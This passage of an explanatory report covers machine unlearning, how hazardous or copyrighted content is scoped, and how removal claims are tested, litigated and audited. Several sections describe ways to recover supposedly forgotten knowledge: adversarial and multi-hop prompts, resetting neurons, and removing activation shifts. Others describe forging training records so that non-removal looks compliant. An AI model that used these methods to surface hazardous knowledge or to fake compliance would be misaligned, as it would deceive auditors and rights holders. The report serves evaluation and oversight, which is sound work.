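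A company can instead ask specialists to work backwards from an attack. They consider what someone would need to do at each stage, which stages most people would fail at, and whether a model's answer would help with those. They leave textbook knowledge available, even though an attacker would need it too, and restrict detailed help with a difficult stage unless many legitimate users depend on it. The specialists write these decisions up as rules with examples, and they label sample questions. The company can then train a filter on the labels or remove similar documents from its training data.

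With anthrax, for example, the rules would let a vet ask how to recognise the disease in cattle but would not let anyone get instructions for spreading it through the air. Specialists would agree on both, but would find it harder to agree on whether to allow a question about how long the spores survive under different conditions, which someone might ask to clean up a farm.

A dispute over bird flu research shows that expert agreement can be unstable. In 2011 two research teams made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board of scientists and security specialists unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers and the board heard new evidence, it recommended publishing both in full, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. The board's members were well informed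 and had only two papers to judge, which is much easier than setting a boundary for all of biology.

The bird flu researchers at least knew which passages were in dispute and could contest the decision with the board. The Dutch government also required one of them, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before sending out his paper. His institution challenged that requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

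A student who gets a refusal from a chatbot is in a weaker position. She may not know which rule her question broke, and she can usually complain only to the company that wrote the rule. Other specialists may be able to persuade the company to change its rules, but only if they know what the rules are.

The company has a good reason not to publish its boundary in detail, since a precise list of the facts most useful to an attacker would itself be dangerous. Partly for this reason, WMDP's public questions cover related knowledge rather than those facts themselves. An outsider can use such questions to test a model roughly, but can't tell from them exactly where the company drew the boundary.

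Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms. The United States, for example, lists pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register. The responsible departments review the list at least every two years and invite public comment on changes. A company can easily check what is on such a list, and anyone can dispute it. But the list controls who may keep the anthrax bacterium, not which facts about anthrax are too dangerous to explain. A filter that blocked every mention of a listed organism would also block a vet's questions about it.

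If the boundary is too wide, it hurts legitimate researchers and students. Many of them work on the topics closest to the hazardous ones, where Rinberg and colleagues found the greatest losses. A company could let verified researchers past its filter, but this would help a professor at a large university more than a student or a scientist at a small laboratory, who may have no biosafety office to vouch for them. The company has little commercial reason to do more, because a wrongful refusal annoys a customer, whereas an answer that helped someone start an epidemic could kill many people and perhaps destroy the company.

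## How compliance can be measured

Once someone has set the boundary of a removal request, the company still has to show that it has complied. If a novelist asks a company to remove her book from its model, the company may send a one-line reply saying it has done so. That reply could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
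|---|---|---|
| The company removed the book from the training data | Records of the data before and after, or a sworn statement | Whether quotations remain in other files, and what existing models learned from the book |
| The weights no longer carry the book's influence | Records of a full retraining without the book, or a close match with a model retrained that way | Whether the model can still produce similar text from other sources |
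| The book no longer appears in outputs | Many test prompts, with no passage from the book in the answers | Whether the weights still hold it, and whether an untried prompt would bring it out |

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a model retrained without the book's file may still quote the opening line, because hundreds of reviews in its training data quote it.

### Records and sworn statements

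A good training record lists every file, the order in which the computer used them, the settings, and the copies of the weights that the company saved during training. It can also include a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. An inspector who has the novel can calculate its fingerprint and look for it in the list. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so failing to find it shows only that this exact file isn't listed. To find another edition or a poor scan, the inspector has to search the training texts for long passages that match the novel.

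Often the only evidence of compliance is the company's own statement. The statement is sometimes made under oath, as in the FTC's orders, but a sworn statement is only as reliable as the records it is based on.

Records are more useful if the company designs its training around them. It can divide the data into, say, 20 equal portions, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. To remove the novel, it then retrains only the model whose portion contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. Bogen and colleagues call this structural removal and note that it gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. But the company has to choose this design before training, and the guarantee covers only the files the company finds.

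### Comparison with a retrained reference

A company that changes the weights directly has to show that the result is as good as a retrained model. The strictest common standard comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the result of a calculation can reveal about one person's data. As Yoon and colleagues set it out, an unlearning method meets the (ε, δ) standard if, for every set S of possible models,

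Pr[M′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with M′ and M(R) swapped. M′ is the unlearned model, M(R) is the retrained reference, and the probabilities reflect the chance involved in training. In words, whatever property one looks for, the unlearned model must be about as likely to have it as a model that never saw the book. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance for exceptions.

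For example, the property could be completing the novel's opening sentence correctly, and 2% of retrained models might have it. If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so the probability that an unlearned model has the property can be at most 2.2%, plus δ. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20 and the limit is 40%, which hardly restricts the company. A δ of 0.01 would allow a method that leaves the book fully intact one time in a hundred. A company that advertises an (ε, δ) guarantee without giving the two numbers has therefore promised very little.

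The guarantee is about the method, so confirming it takes a mathematical proof and can't be done by looking at one finished model. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all methods with such proofs are for older kinds of machine learning, such as sorting pictures into categories, and don't carry over directly to generative models.

Researchers therefore usually measure the distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists two common ways to do this: comparing the models' weights number by number, and comparing the probabilities they give to possible outputs. Among the best-known benchmarks, TOFU scores forgetting against a retrained model. MUSE does so for one of its privacy measures but otherwise treats less overlap with the original text as better. RWKU and WMDP use no retrained model, so a good result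 on them shows only that the model answers fewer questions correctly.

Fewer correct answers are not always better, as Yoon and colleagues stress. A model that never saw the novel may know from reviews who the murderer is. If the unlearned model refuses every question about the plot, it differs from this reference model, even though it would score very well on a test that counts correct answers as failures.

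The main obstacle is the expense of training a reference model. TOFU can include one because a model learns about its fictional authors in a short extra round of training, which researchers can repeat with some authors left out. For a novel in the original training data, the company would have to repeat the whole training run, and it could then use the new model instead of the old one. Researchers therefore mostly use the comparison to test removal methods on small models, hoping the methods work equally well on large ones.

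### Membership inference

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts each word, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. If the average score is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the text. This can produce false positives when the text is conventional, like a press release, or quoted on other pages, because a model may predict such text well without having been trained on it.

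The test is weak evidence about one document. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 20% of the texts that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not, and that the novelist initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on her book. A positive result would raise her estimate to 80%, but a negative result would lower it only to 46%, because the test misses most training texts. If her initial estimate were 1%, even a positive result would raise it only to about 4%.

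Real tests can be even weaker. In a Stanford student report, Mou writes that such tests generally fail on a language model's original training data, citing work by Pratyush Maini, Michael Duan and others. Those data are vast, and the model usually sees them only once. Mou expects the tests to work better at detecting traces left by an unlearning method, since such methods go over the forget set several times.

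Weak signals add up over many documents. With the same invented rates, a publisher with 10,000 articles would expect about 500 flags if none of them were in the data and 2,000 if all of them were. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, so the publisher would have good evidence about its archive as a whole, but little about any single article.

Unlearning can also go too far. If the company pushes the model's predictions for the novel far below those for comparable books, an outsider may infer that someone asked for its removal. Graßhoff and colleagues describe a related risk, that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can compare the answers and, in some studies, reconstruct the deleted data. A company that keeps the old version available so that people can check the new one may therefore expose what it meant to remove.

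### Planted markers

A planted marker, or canary, lets the tester know the rate of false positives in advance. An author can generate 1,000 random strings of words, pick one at random and publish it on the page with her text. Later she has someone check the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the page, the planted string has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. After a successful removal, it should no longer stand out from the others.

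Wang and colleagues describe a variation in which the tester plants examples that teach the model an odd response to a hidden cue. If the model still gives that response to the cue after the removal, the method has failed.

Markers have to be in the data before training, so they can't help a novelist whose unmarked book is already in a model. A data-cleaning program may also delete a marker as a strange string but keep the chapter around it. Graßhoff and colleagues add that canaries usually require control over the training data, which the developer has but the company that received the request may not. Results also vary with the design of the marker and the prompt. If a model reproduces 3% of a developer's canaries, that figure describes its memorisation in general and doesn't settle whether it has memorised a particular patient's address.

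### How many clean answers are enough

The usual evidence that content no longer appears is a set of test prompts with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tries all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tries without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that received a million such prompts a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tries without a failure.

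The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n. GEMA's identical prompts in the Suno case ranged from 4 to 176 per song, and the difference matters a great deal for rare outputs:

| Tries | Chance of seeing it, if it appears in 1% of tries | If it appears in 0.1% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 176 | 83% | 16% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

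If a company tries four times to make a model output a work and a rights holder tries 176 times, they can truthfully report opposite results. The company's four failures are almost no evidence that the model can't output the work, since the rights holder has shown that it can. Both should publish how many tries they made.

The tries also have to be independent. Many models can run with the randomness switched off. The same prompt then always gives the same answer, so three hundred repeats count as only one try.

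### Why the choice of prompts matters more

A failure rate depends on the set of prompts used to measure it. Suppose one wording, which one user in 10,000 chooses, always makes the model recite the novel's first chapter. A test with 300 ordinary prompts has a 3% chance of including that wording, and one with 3,000 has a 26% chance, but a tester who thinks of the wording can find the failure with one prompt.

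Direct questions tend to understate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), five unlearning methods left more knowledge recoverable from most of the models through questions that required combining several facts than through questions that asked for one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a likely reason. A model can infer a deleted fact from related ones it retains, even if it holds them with little confidence.

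The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds a further weakness in TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP, which all use a fixed list of prompts written in advance. But a determined person who knows how the company changed the model will adapt their approach. The survey found no standard benchmark that tests a model against such a person who also has access to its weights.

The prompts must also include questions that the model should still answer, or over-blocking goes unnoticed. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for questions that models could no longer answer after unlearning. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of their test questions, although the original model could answer them. Because they searched for weak spots, this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter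 one.

### The Microsoft and Amherst study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how far a good benchmark score can mislead. They trained a small Llama model on 20 questions and answers about each of TOFU's 200 fictional authors, then used six methods to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors.

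The main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test that compares the probabilities the unlearned model and a retrained one give to right and wrong answers. A score near 1 means the test found hardly any difference. Three methods that change the weights scored between 0.92 and nearly 1, whether removing two authors or twenty. A fourth, RMU, was less consistent. The last two methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their scores fell almost to zero when there were twenty authors to remove, although they had done much better on their inventors' own measures.

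The researchers then attacked the four models whose weights had been changed, using the version that was meant to have forgotten two authors. Another model wrote eight kinds of prompts and revised them when they failed. A further model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

| Model | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
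|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Microsoft Research's November summary, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. One method with an almost perfect score had reduced leaks by only about 13 percentage points.

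Leakage also varied with the kind of prompt. AltPO leaked in 45% of its replies to one kind and 90% of its replies to two others, so a test using only the first would have made the method look twice as good. How much a prompt type and question revealed from one model did little to predict how much they would reveal from another, so a test that works well on one method may miss another's failures.

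The exact percentages are uncertain. The attack covered 40 questions about two people. When a person checked ten of the replies, the automatic judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. The paper also uses the model before unlearning as its baseline. A model never trained on information about the authors would be a better baseline, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, the paper showcases the model's ability to still give the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, as the name suggests. Guessing could account for some of the leaks, but probably not most of them.

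Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced far fewer leaks, with only 33 in 1,116 replies. The study found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but this part of it measured leaks by counting overlapping words, which may have missed correct answers in another script. By contrast, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tested a different method on a multilingual version of TOFU, found that changing the language could overturn the conclusion that a model had forgotten. It recommends that anyone who reports successful forgetting also report which ways of reaching the content they tested. It also warns that a model may store real personal data from its original training differently from fictional facts that researchers add later, a limitation that applies to the Amherst study too.

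### Looking inside the weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for the content directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked for hazardous computer security knowledge in published models that other researchers had trained to forget it. They concluded that most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

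In the usual test, the model picks one of four letters, and some of the unlearned models got close to 25% right, as they would by guessing. Shone and Dunlap first changed the scoring to compare the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

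This result alone doesn't prove much, because a well-phrased answer could rank first even if the model knew nothing about the subject. The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, the small units that do its calculations. In several models, resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state brought some right answers back to first place. With two of the methods, unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals in one common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a shift doesn't add knowledge of computer security, so the facts must still have been in the models.

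*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also recovered forgotten answers by adding a single adjustment to a model's internal signals. Adjustments derived from English and Chinese questions worked about equally well. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes from the probabilities behind a model's answers, though a user who saw only the answers might have thought the postcodes were gone.

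The tools don't always give the same result. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2025 paper on related facts, trained a small decoder to read each layer of an unlearned model. The decoder recovered sensitive content on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even from models that didn't reveal it when asked normally. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used a different readout and found that after RMU and NPO, two of the methods in the Amherst study, the signal dropped to the level of facts the model had never known. That paper counts knowledge as erased if no prompt brings it back, even if a little further training can. An empty readout therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

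Testing a model by training it further may put the removed information back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests do this, so nobody can tell which information the model had retained and which the test added. It also objects that scores depend heavily on the form of the task, such as multiple choice.

An earlier experiment addresses the first objection well. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy. Since the retraining didn't include the tested facts, the models must have kept them. A company that claims to have removed content from a model's weights should have to pass this kind of test, though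 passing wouldn't rule out recovery by some other method.

### Whether weights can prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an expert with unlimited time and full access to a model's weights could not, in principle, determine whether the model complies with a removal request.

The argument starts from how training works. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the average change to the weights that would improve the model's predictions for the batch, and makes that change. Only the average counts, so a different batch can produce almost the same change. The company could therefore reach the same final weights without ever using the novel, and someone who has only the weights can't tell whether it did.

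Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from Lego blocks lent by several friends. One friend wants her block back, and the builder has an identical spare from someone else. He can give her the spare and leave the castle as it is. If he paints well, he can even make another block look like hers.

The researchers extend the argument to training records. The company has the complete record of its training run, so it could replace the batches that contained the novel and present the result as a record of training without it. The researchers call this forging and found that it worked on standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step. They conclude that if unlearning is defined as closeness to a retrained model's weights, a company could satisfy the definition without changing anything. They also conclude that the only claim an outsider can audit is that the company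 followed a particular procedure, which requires evidence of how it did so.

Later researchers have mostly disputed the claim that training records can be forged convincingly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forged batches leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between computers, so a verifier who repeats the training steps would notice them. Teodora Baluta and colleagues considered exact forging unrealistic because tiny rounding errors grow during training.

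Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how many data points could stand in for a given one. If a forged point may differ in its effect on the weights by at most a small tolerance t, they show that, under some technical assumptions, the volume of suitable points shrinks at least as fast as

t^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the point can change with little effect on training. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks this limit by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Someone picking data at random would practically never find a suitable point. A forger wouldn't pick at random, of course, and Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could construct such points deliberately. They expect constructed data to look so unusual that statistical tests on the batches would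 expose them.

These replies make forged training records a much smaller worry than they seemed in 2021. But they all depend on a verifier who has the records and can repeat or examine the training steps, which is close to the audit that Thudi and colleagues asked for. None of them shows that the weights alone can prove a removal, so a patient who objects to the use of her medical records still needs evidence about the process. The problem can also arise without forgery. If two newspapers printed the same agency report and only one asks for removal, a model retrained without that newspaper's copy may be almost identical to the old one.

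### Cryptographic proofs

*Proof of Unlearning* (2022) warns that a dishonest provider may pass some checks without removing anything. Cryptographers are trying to prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used.

The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the contents of its training set without disclosing them. After a removal request, it commits to a second set without the novel. It then produces a proof that the new weights came from running an agreed procedure on the second set. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the other authors' books. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is one such design and includes defences against two published methods of forging. For the proof to protect users, the company also has to show that its product runs on the weights the proof covers.

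Such a proof would be better evidence of the process than any sworn statement, but producing one takes far more computing than the calculation itself. That is a serious obstacle for a model whose training already occupies a data centre for weeks. The proof also covers only the data the company committed to. If that data still contains a second edition of the novel with a corrected misprint, the proof will be valid even though the novel hasn't been fully removed.

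## Who checks compliance and settles disputes

A lawsuit over song lyrics has led to one of the few public procedures for rights holders to submit evidence that a model still produces their work.

In October 2023 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and listed 500 songs in their complaint. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during a case, to make Anthropic keep its safeguards against lyrics in outputs and stop training new models on their lyrics. The two sides settled the question of safeguards themselves in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in San Jose signed in January 2025.

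### The Concord agreement, clause by clause

The agreement concerns what it calls Guardrails, which it defines only as measures by which "Anthropic asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs".

Under clause 6(a), Anthropic must keep the existing safeguards in its current models and products. In new ones, it must apply consistent safeguards to both user input and output. It may change the safeguards if this doesn't "materially diminish" how well they work. But the agreement records no failure rate or test prompts. If the filter let through 1% of requests for lyrics in 2025 and 3% in 2026, the publishers could prove the decline only if someone had measured both rates.

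Clause 6(b) lets the publishers notify Anthropic in writing, at any time during the case, that its safeguards aren't stopping Claude from reproducing their lyrics "in whole or in part" or from creating works derived from their songs. The procedure covers every song they own or control, which they put at millions. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic must then explain in detail, in writing, when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't.

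So Claude can recite a verse without Anthropic breaching the agreement. Anthropic could satisfy clause 6(b) by investigating and then declining to act. The publishers could then ask the court for a quick hearing, and clause 6(c) lets the court enforce the agreement. But the publishers would have to show that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards or mishandled a notice, or else ask for a new order.

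The procedure has no fixed deadline and no independent tester. Its main strength is the written answer, because a judge can review a stated refusal much more easily than a failure to reply. Neither side has to publish the notices or the answers, so unless these appear in a court filing, outsiders can't tell how often the publishers have used the procedure. Under Clause 8, the dispute about training remains open and Anthropic admits no wrongdoing.

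### What has happened in the case since

In March 2025 Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics. According to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, she found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm. She also dismissed most of the publishers' claims, but let them try again. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers had not shown that Claude's users infringed copyright or that Anthropic knew about it.

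The publishers' second attempt succeeded in October 2025, partly because of the safeguards. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* reports that Lee gave weight to their argument about knowledge. Anthropic had built filters against lyrics before the lawsuit, so it presumably knew that users were asking for lyrics. At this stage a judge only decides whether the alleged facts would support the claim if they were true, so Complete Music Update went too far when it wrote that the safeguards prove Anthropic's knowledge.

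This gives companies a reason not to build filters, since a filter can become evidence against them. It is probably not a strong reason, because a company without a filter would produce more infringing text and could hardly claim ignorance after the first few complaints.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. They want her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, in training and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic wants the opposite ruling. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) lists a July hearing date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the hearing took place on 21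 October and ended without a ruling.

Lee's questions were largely about boundaries. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which Claude had assembled from existing songs, might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on 30 October, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). If she decides that mash-ups are fair use, the publishers could still report them under clause 6(b), which covers parts of lyrics and derived works and doesn't mention fair use. Anthropic could refuse to block them, but it wouldn't be obliged to refuse.

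Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November Lee also dismissed claims in a second lawsuit, over more than 20,000 songs, against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and again allowed the publishers to amend them. More than three years after the first lawsuit began, the publishers have obtained only one of the two things they wanted from the preliminary injunction, Anthropic's commitment to keep its safeguards.

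### Other places to take a dispute

Private individuals can complain to a data protection authority. Most other disputes can go through either a quick procedure that the company controls or a slow one whose outcome binds the company.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | Time limit | Who pays | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concord agreement | Anthropic, then the judge | Outputs that the publishers report | None fixed | Each side, in practice | Only the judge's order |
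| Complaint contact under the EU code | The AI company | The rights holder's complaint | "Reasonable time" | Each side, in practice | No |
| Platform's internal complaint system | The platform | The post and the complaint | None fixed | The platform | On the platform, if it agrees |
| Certified out-of-court body | The body | What both sides send it | 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | Mostly the platform | No |
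| Court-appointed expert | The judge, with the expert's advice | Whatever the judge orders the company to open | The judge sets it | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The judge's ruling is |
| Proceedings for breach of an injunction | The judge | Proof of a particular breach | None fixed | Often the loser | Yes, with penalties |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to name a contact for rights holders and to accept complaints that they have broken the chapter's commitments. One of those commitments is to use proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs. A collecting society such as GEMA can complain for its members. The company must handle complaints diligently, but it may ignore a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one it has already answered.

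Unlike the Concord agreement, the code doesn't require a detailed written refusal. It is also voluntary, and while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine providers of these models since August 2026, but under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, it isn't supposed to check training data work by work. A songwriter whose complaint isn't resolved therefore still has to go to court.

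Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months to contest a removal, free of charge. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Under Article 21, either person can then take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses but acted in good faith doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

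Platforms' internal systems handle far more disputes than the outside bodies do. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through the internal systems in roughly the first two years of the Act, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. People are more likely to pursue a case they think they can win, so the 52% isn't the platforms' general error rate. Some of the reversals may also be defaults, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decides for the user if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Such a rule would be useful for removal claims, where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

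Chatbots mostly fall outside this system. Articles 20 and 21 apply to services that store what users post and spread it to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer goes privately to one person. Classifying a chatbot with web search as a search engine wouldn't bring it under these two articles, because they don't cover search engines. They do cover an AI-made video once someone posts it on a social network. Its maker can appeal if the network removes it, but she couldn't have appealed if the generator had refused to make it.

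**Court-appointed experts.** An American federal judge can appoint a technical expert instead of relying only on experts paid by the parties. In the Napster case, Judge Patel appointed a technical adviser to help her assess whether the company's filter worked. Napster objected that she had delegated her role as judge, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because she had made the decisions herself. A similar adviser could test a model with prompts that neither side had seen, and could inspect the model without giving it to the plaintiff. The adviser couldn't say whether a mash-up is fair use, though, so the judge would have to set the boundary first.

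In an American federal court, a party alleging contempt for breach of an injunction must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a court shouldn't find contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct. Vague wording therefore helps the company. A novelist with an order against outputs "substantially similar" to her book may win easily if the model copies a chapter, but lose if it retells the story with new names.

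In Germany, the winner of the original case has to prove the breach and show that the company was at least negligent. Any fine goes to the state. Because only the company knows what it did in training, the court can expect it to explain facts that the other side can't find out, and can treat a vague denial as an admission.

The Munich judgment against OpenAI prohibits it from storing the lyrics in its models and from outputting them. GEMA originally proved storage by getting ChatGPT to recite the lyrics. An effective output filter would let OpenAI comply with the ban on outputs, but it would also hide the evidence GEMA would use to show a breach of the ban on storage. GEMA would then need a way to examine the models without the filter.

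### What an auditor would need to see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders can't assess an AI model properly just by querying it. They distinguished querying from access to the model's inner workings and from access to the data, code and records behind it. The access needed to audit a removal claim would depend on what the company says it has done.

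An auditor who can only query the model can find out whether the product people use still produces the content, and can catch a company whose claim to have removed it is plainly false. But she can't tell whether the company removed the content from the model or only filters it out of the answers. The company also sees her prompts, and could block those wordings without fixing the problem. She should therefore use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise as hers, and save some prompts for a second test.

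With the weights, she can run the model without its filters and test whether it still stores the content. GEMA would need this access. She can use it to show that a company only suppressed what it claims to have removed, but she can't use it to prove that the company trained the model without a given file.

The auditor needs training records for that, so she can search the data for the file and repeat some training steps. She also has to confirm that the model she inspected is the one customers use. Otherwise a company could retrain a small model for the auditor and leave the old one in its product. A company that only adapts someone else's model may have no training records. Graßhoff and colleagues note that there is still no standard way for a controller to verify unlearning.

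In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that safety testing of only the final version misses problems that arise earlier in development. For most removal requests, though, full access would be excessive. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her phone number needs a test of its outputs. Gray and Smith report that the researchers at their 2025 meeting wanted each test to match the purpose of the removal. A copyright complaint about copied text calls for a check on wording, while a privacy complaint calls for a check on whether the model still reveals the facts in any wording.

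### Secrets and other people's data

A list of training files may be both the best evidence of a removal and one of the company's most valuable secrets. Courts usually let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect such material under a confidentiality order. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's team searched training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, after the Times and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the newspapers' work. Inspection on the company's own machines protects its secrets but makes the inspector depend on the company, so a neutral third party should at least keep a copy of the inspector's results.

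An audit can also expose people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, although the users had never agreed to this. A conversation can still identify someone after names are removed, since people tell chatbots a great deal about their lives.

For a single person's request, the auditor could search only for details the person supplied and report only whether the model produced them. Queries about one patient may still reveal another's diagnosis, so the auditor would need a duty to delete such results without sharing them.

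### Who picks and pays the auditor

If the company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. If the requester has to pay, only large rights holders will be able to afford an audit. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this for the largest platforms, which must pay for a yearly audit. The platform still chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it certain other services in the previous year, charge a fee that depends on the result, or stay for more than ten years in a row.

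It would be better for a public authority to accredit, assign and pay the auditors, using a levy on developers. Under the Act, regulators already certify out-of-court bodies for independence and expertise, so accreditation wouldn't be a new task. The levy would have to come from many companies, or the authority would itself depend on two or three of them.

No system can audit every request, so an auditor would do better to draw a random sample of the requests a company says it has met, as accountants do with invoices. As with test prompts, 300 checks without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. The auditor should also draw a separate sample of refusals, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by granting only the easy requests.

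### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators study safety, but the terms they work under show what companies will currently accept.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers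 the redactions justified.

METR's first report under roughly these conditions shows how much such categories can cover. The report was about the pace of Anthropic's research, and METR accepted no payment for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A removal audit would face the same problem, because training data are among the things companies most want to keep secret.

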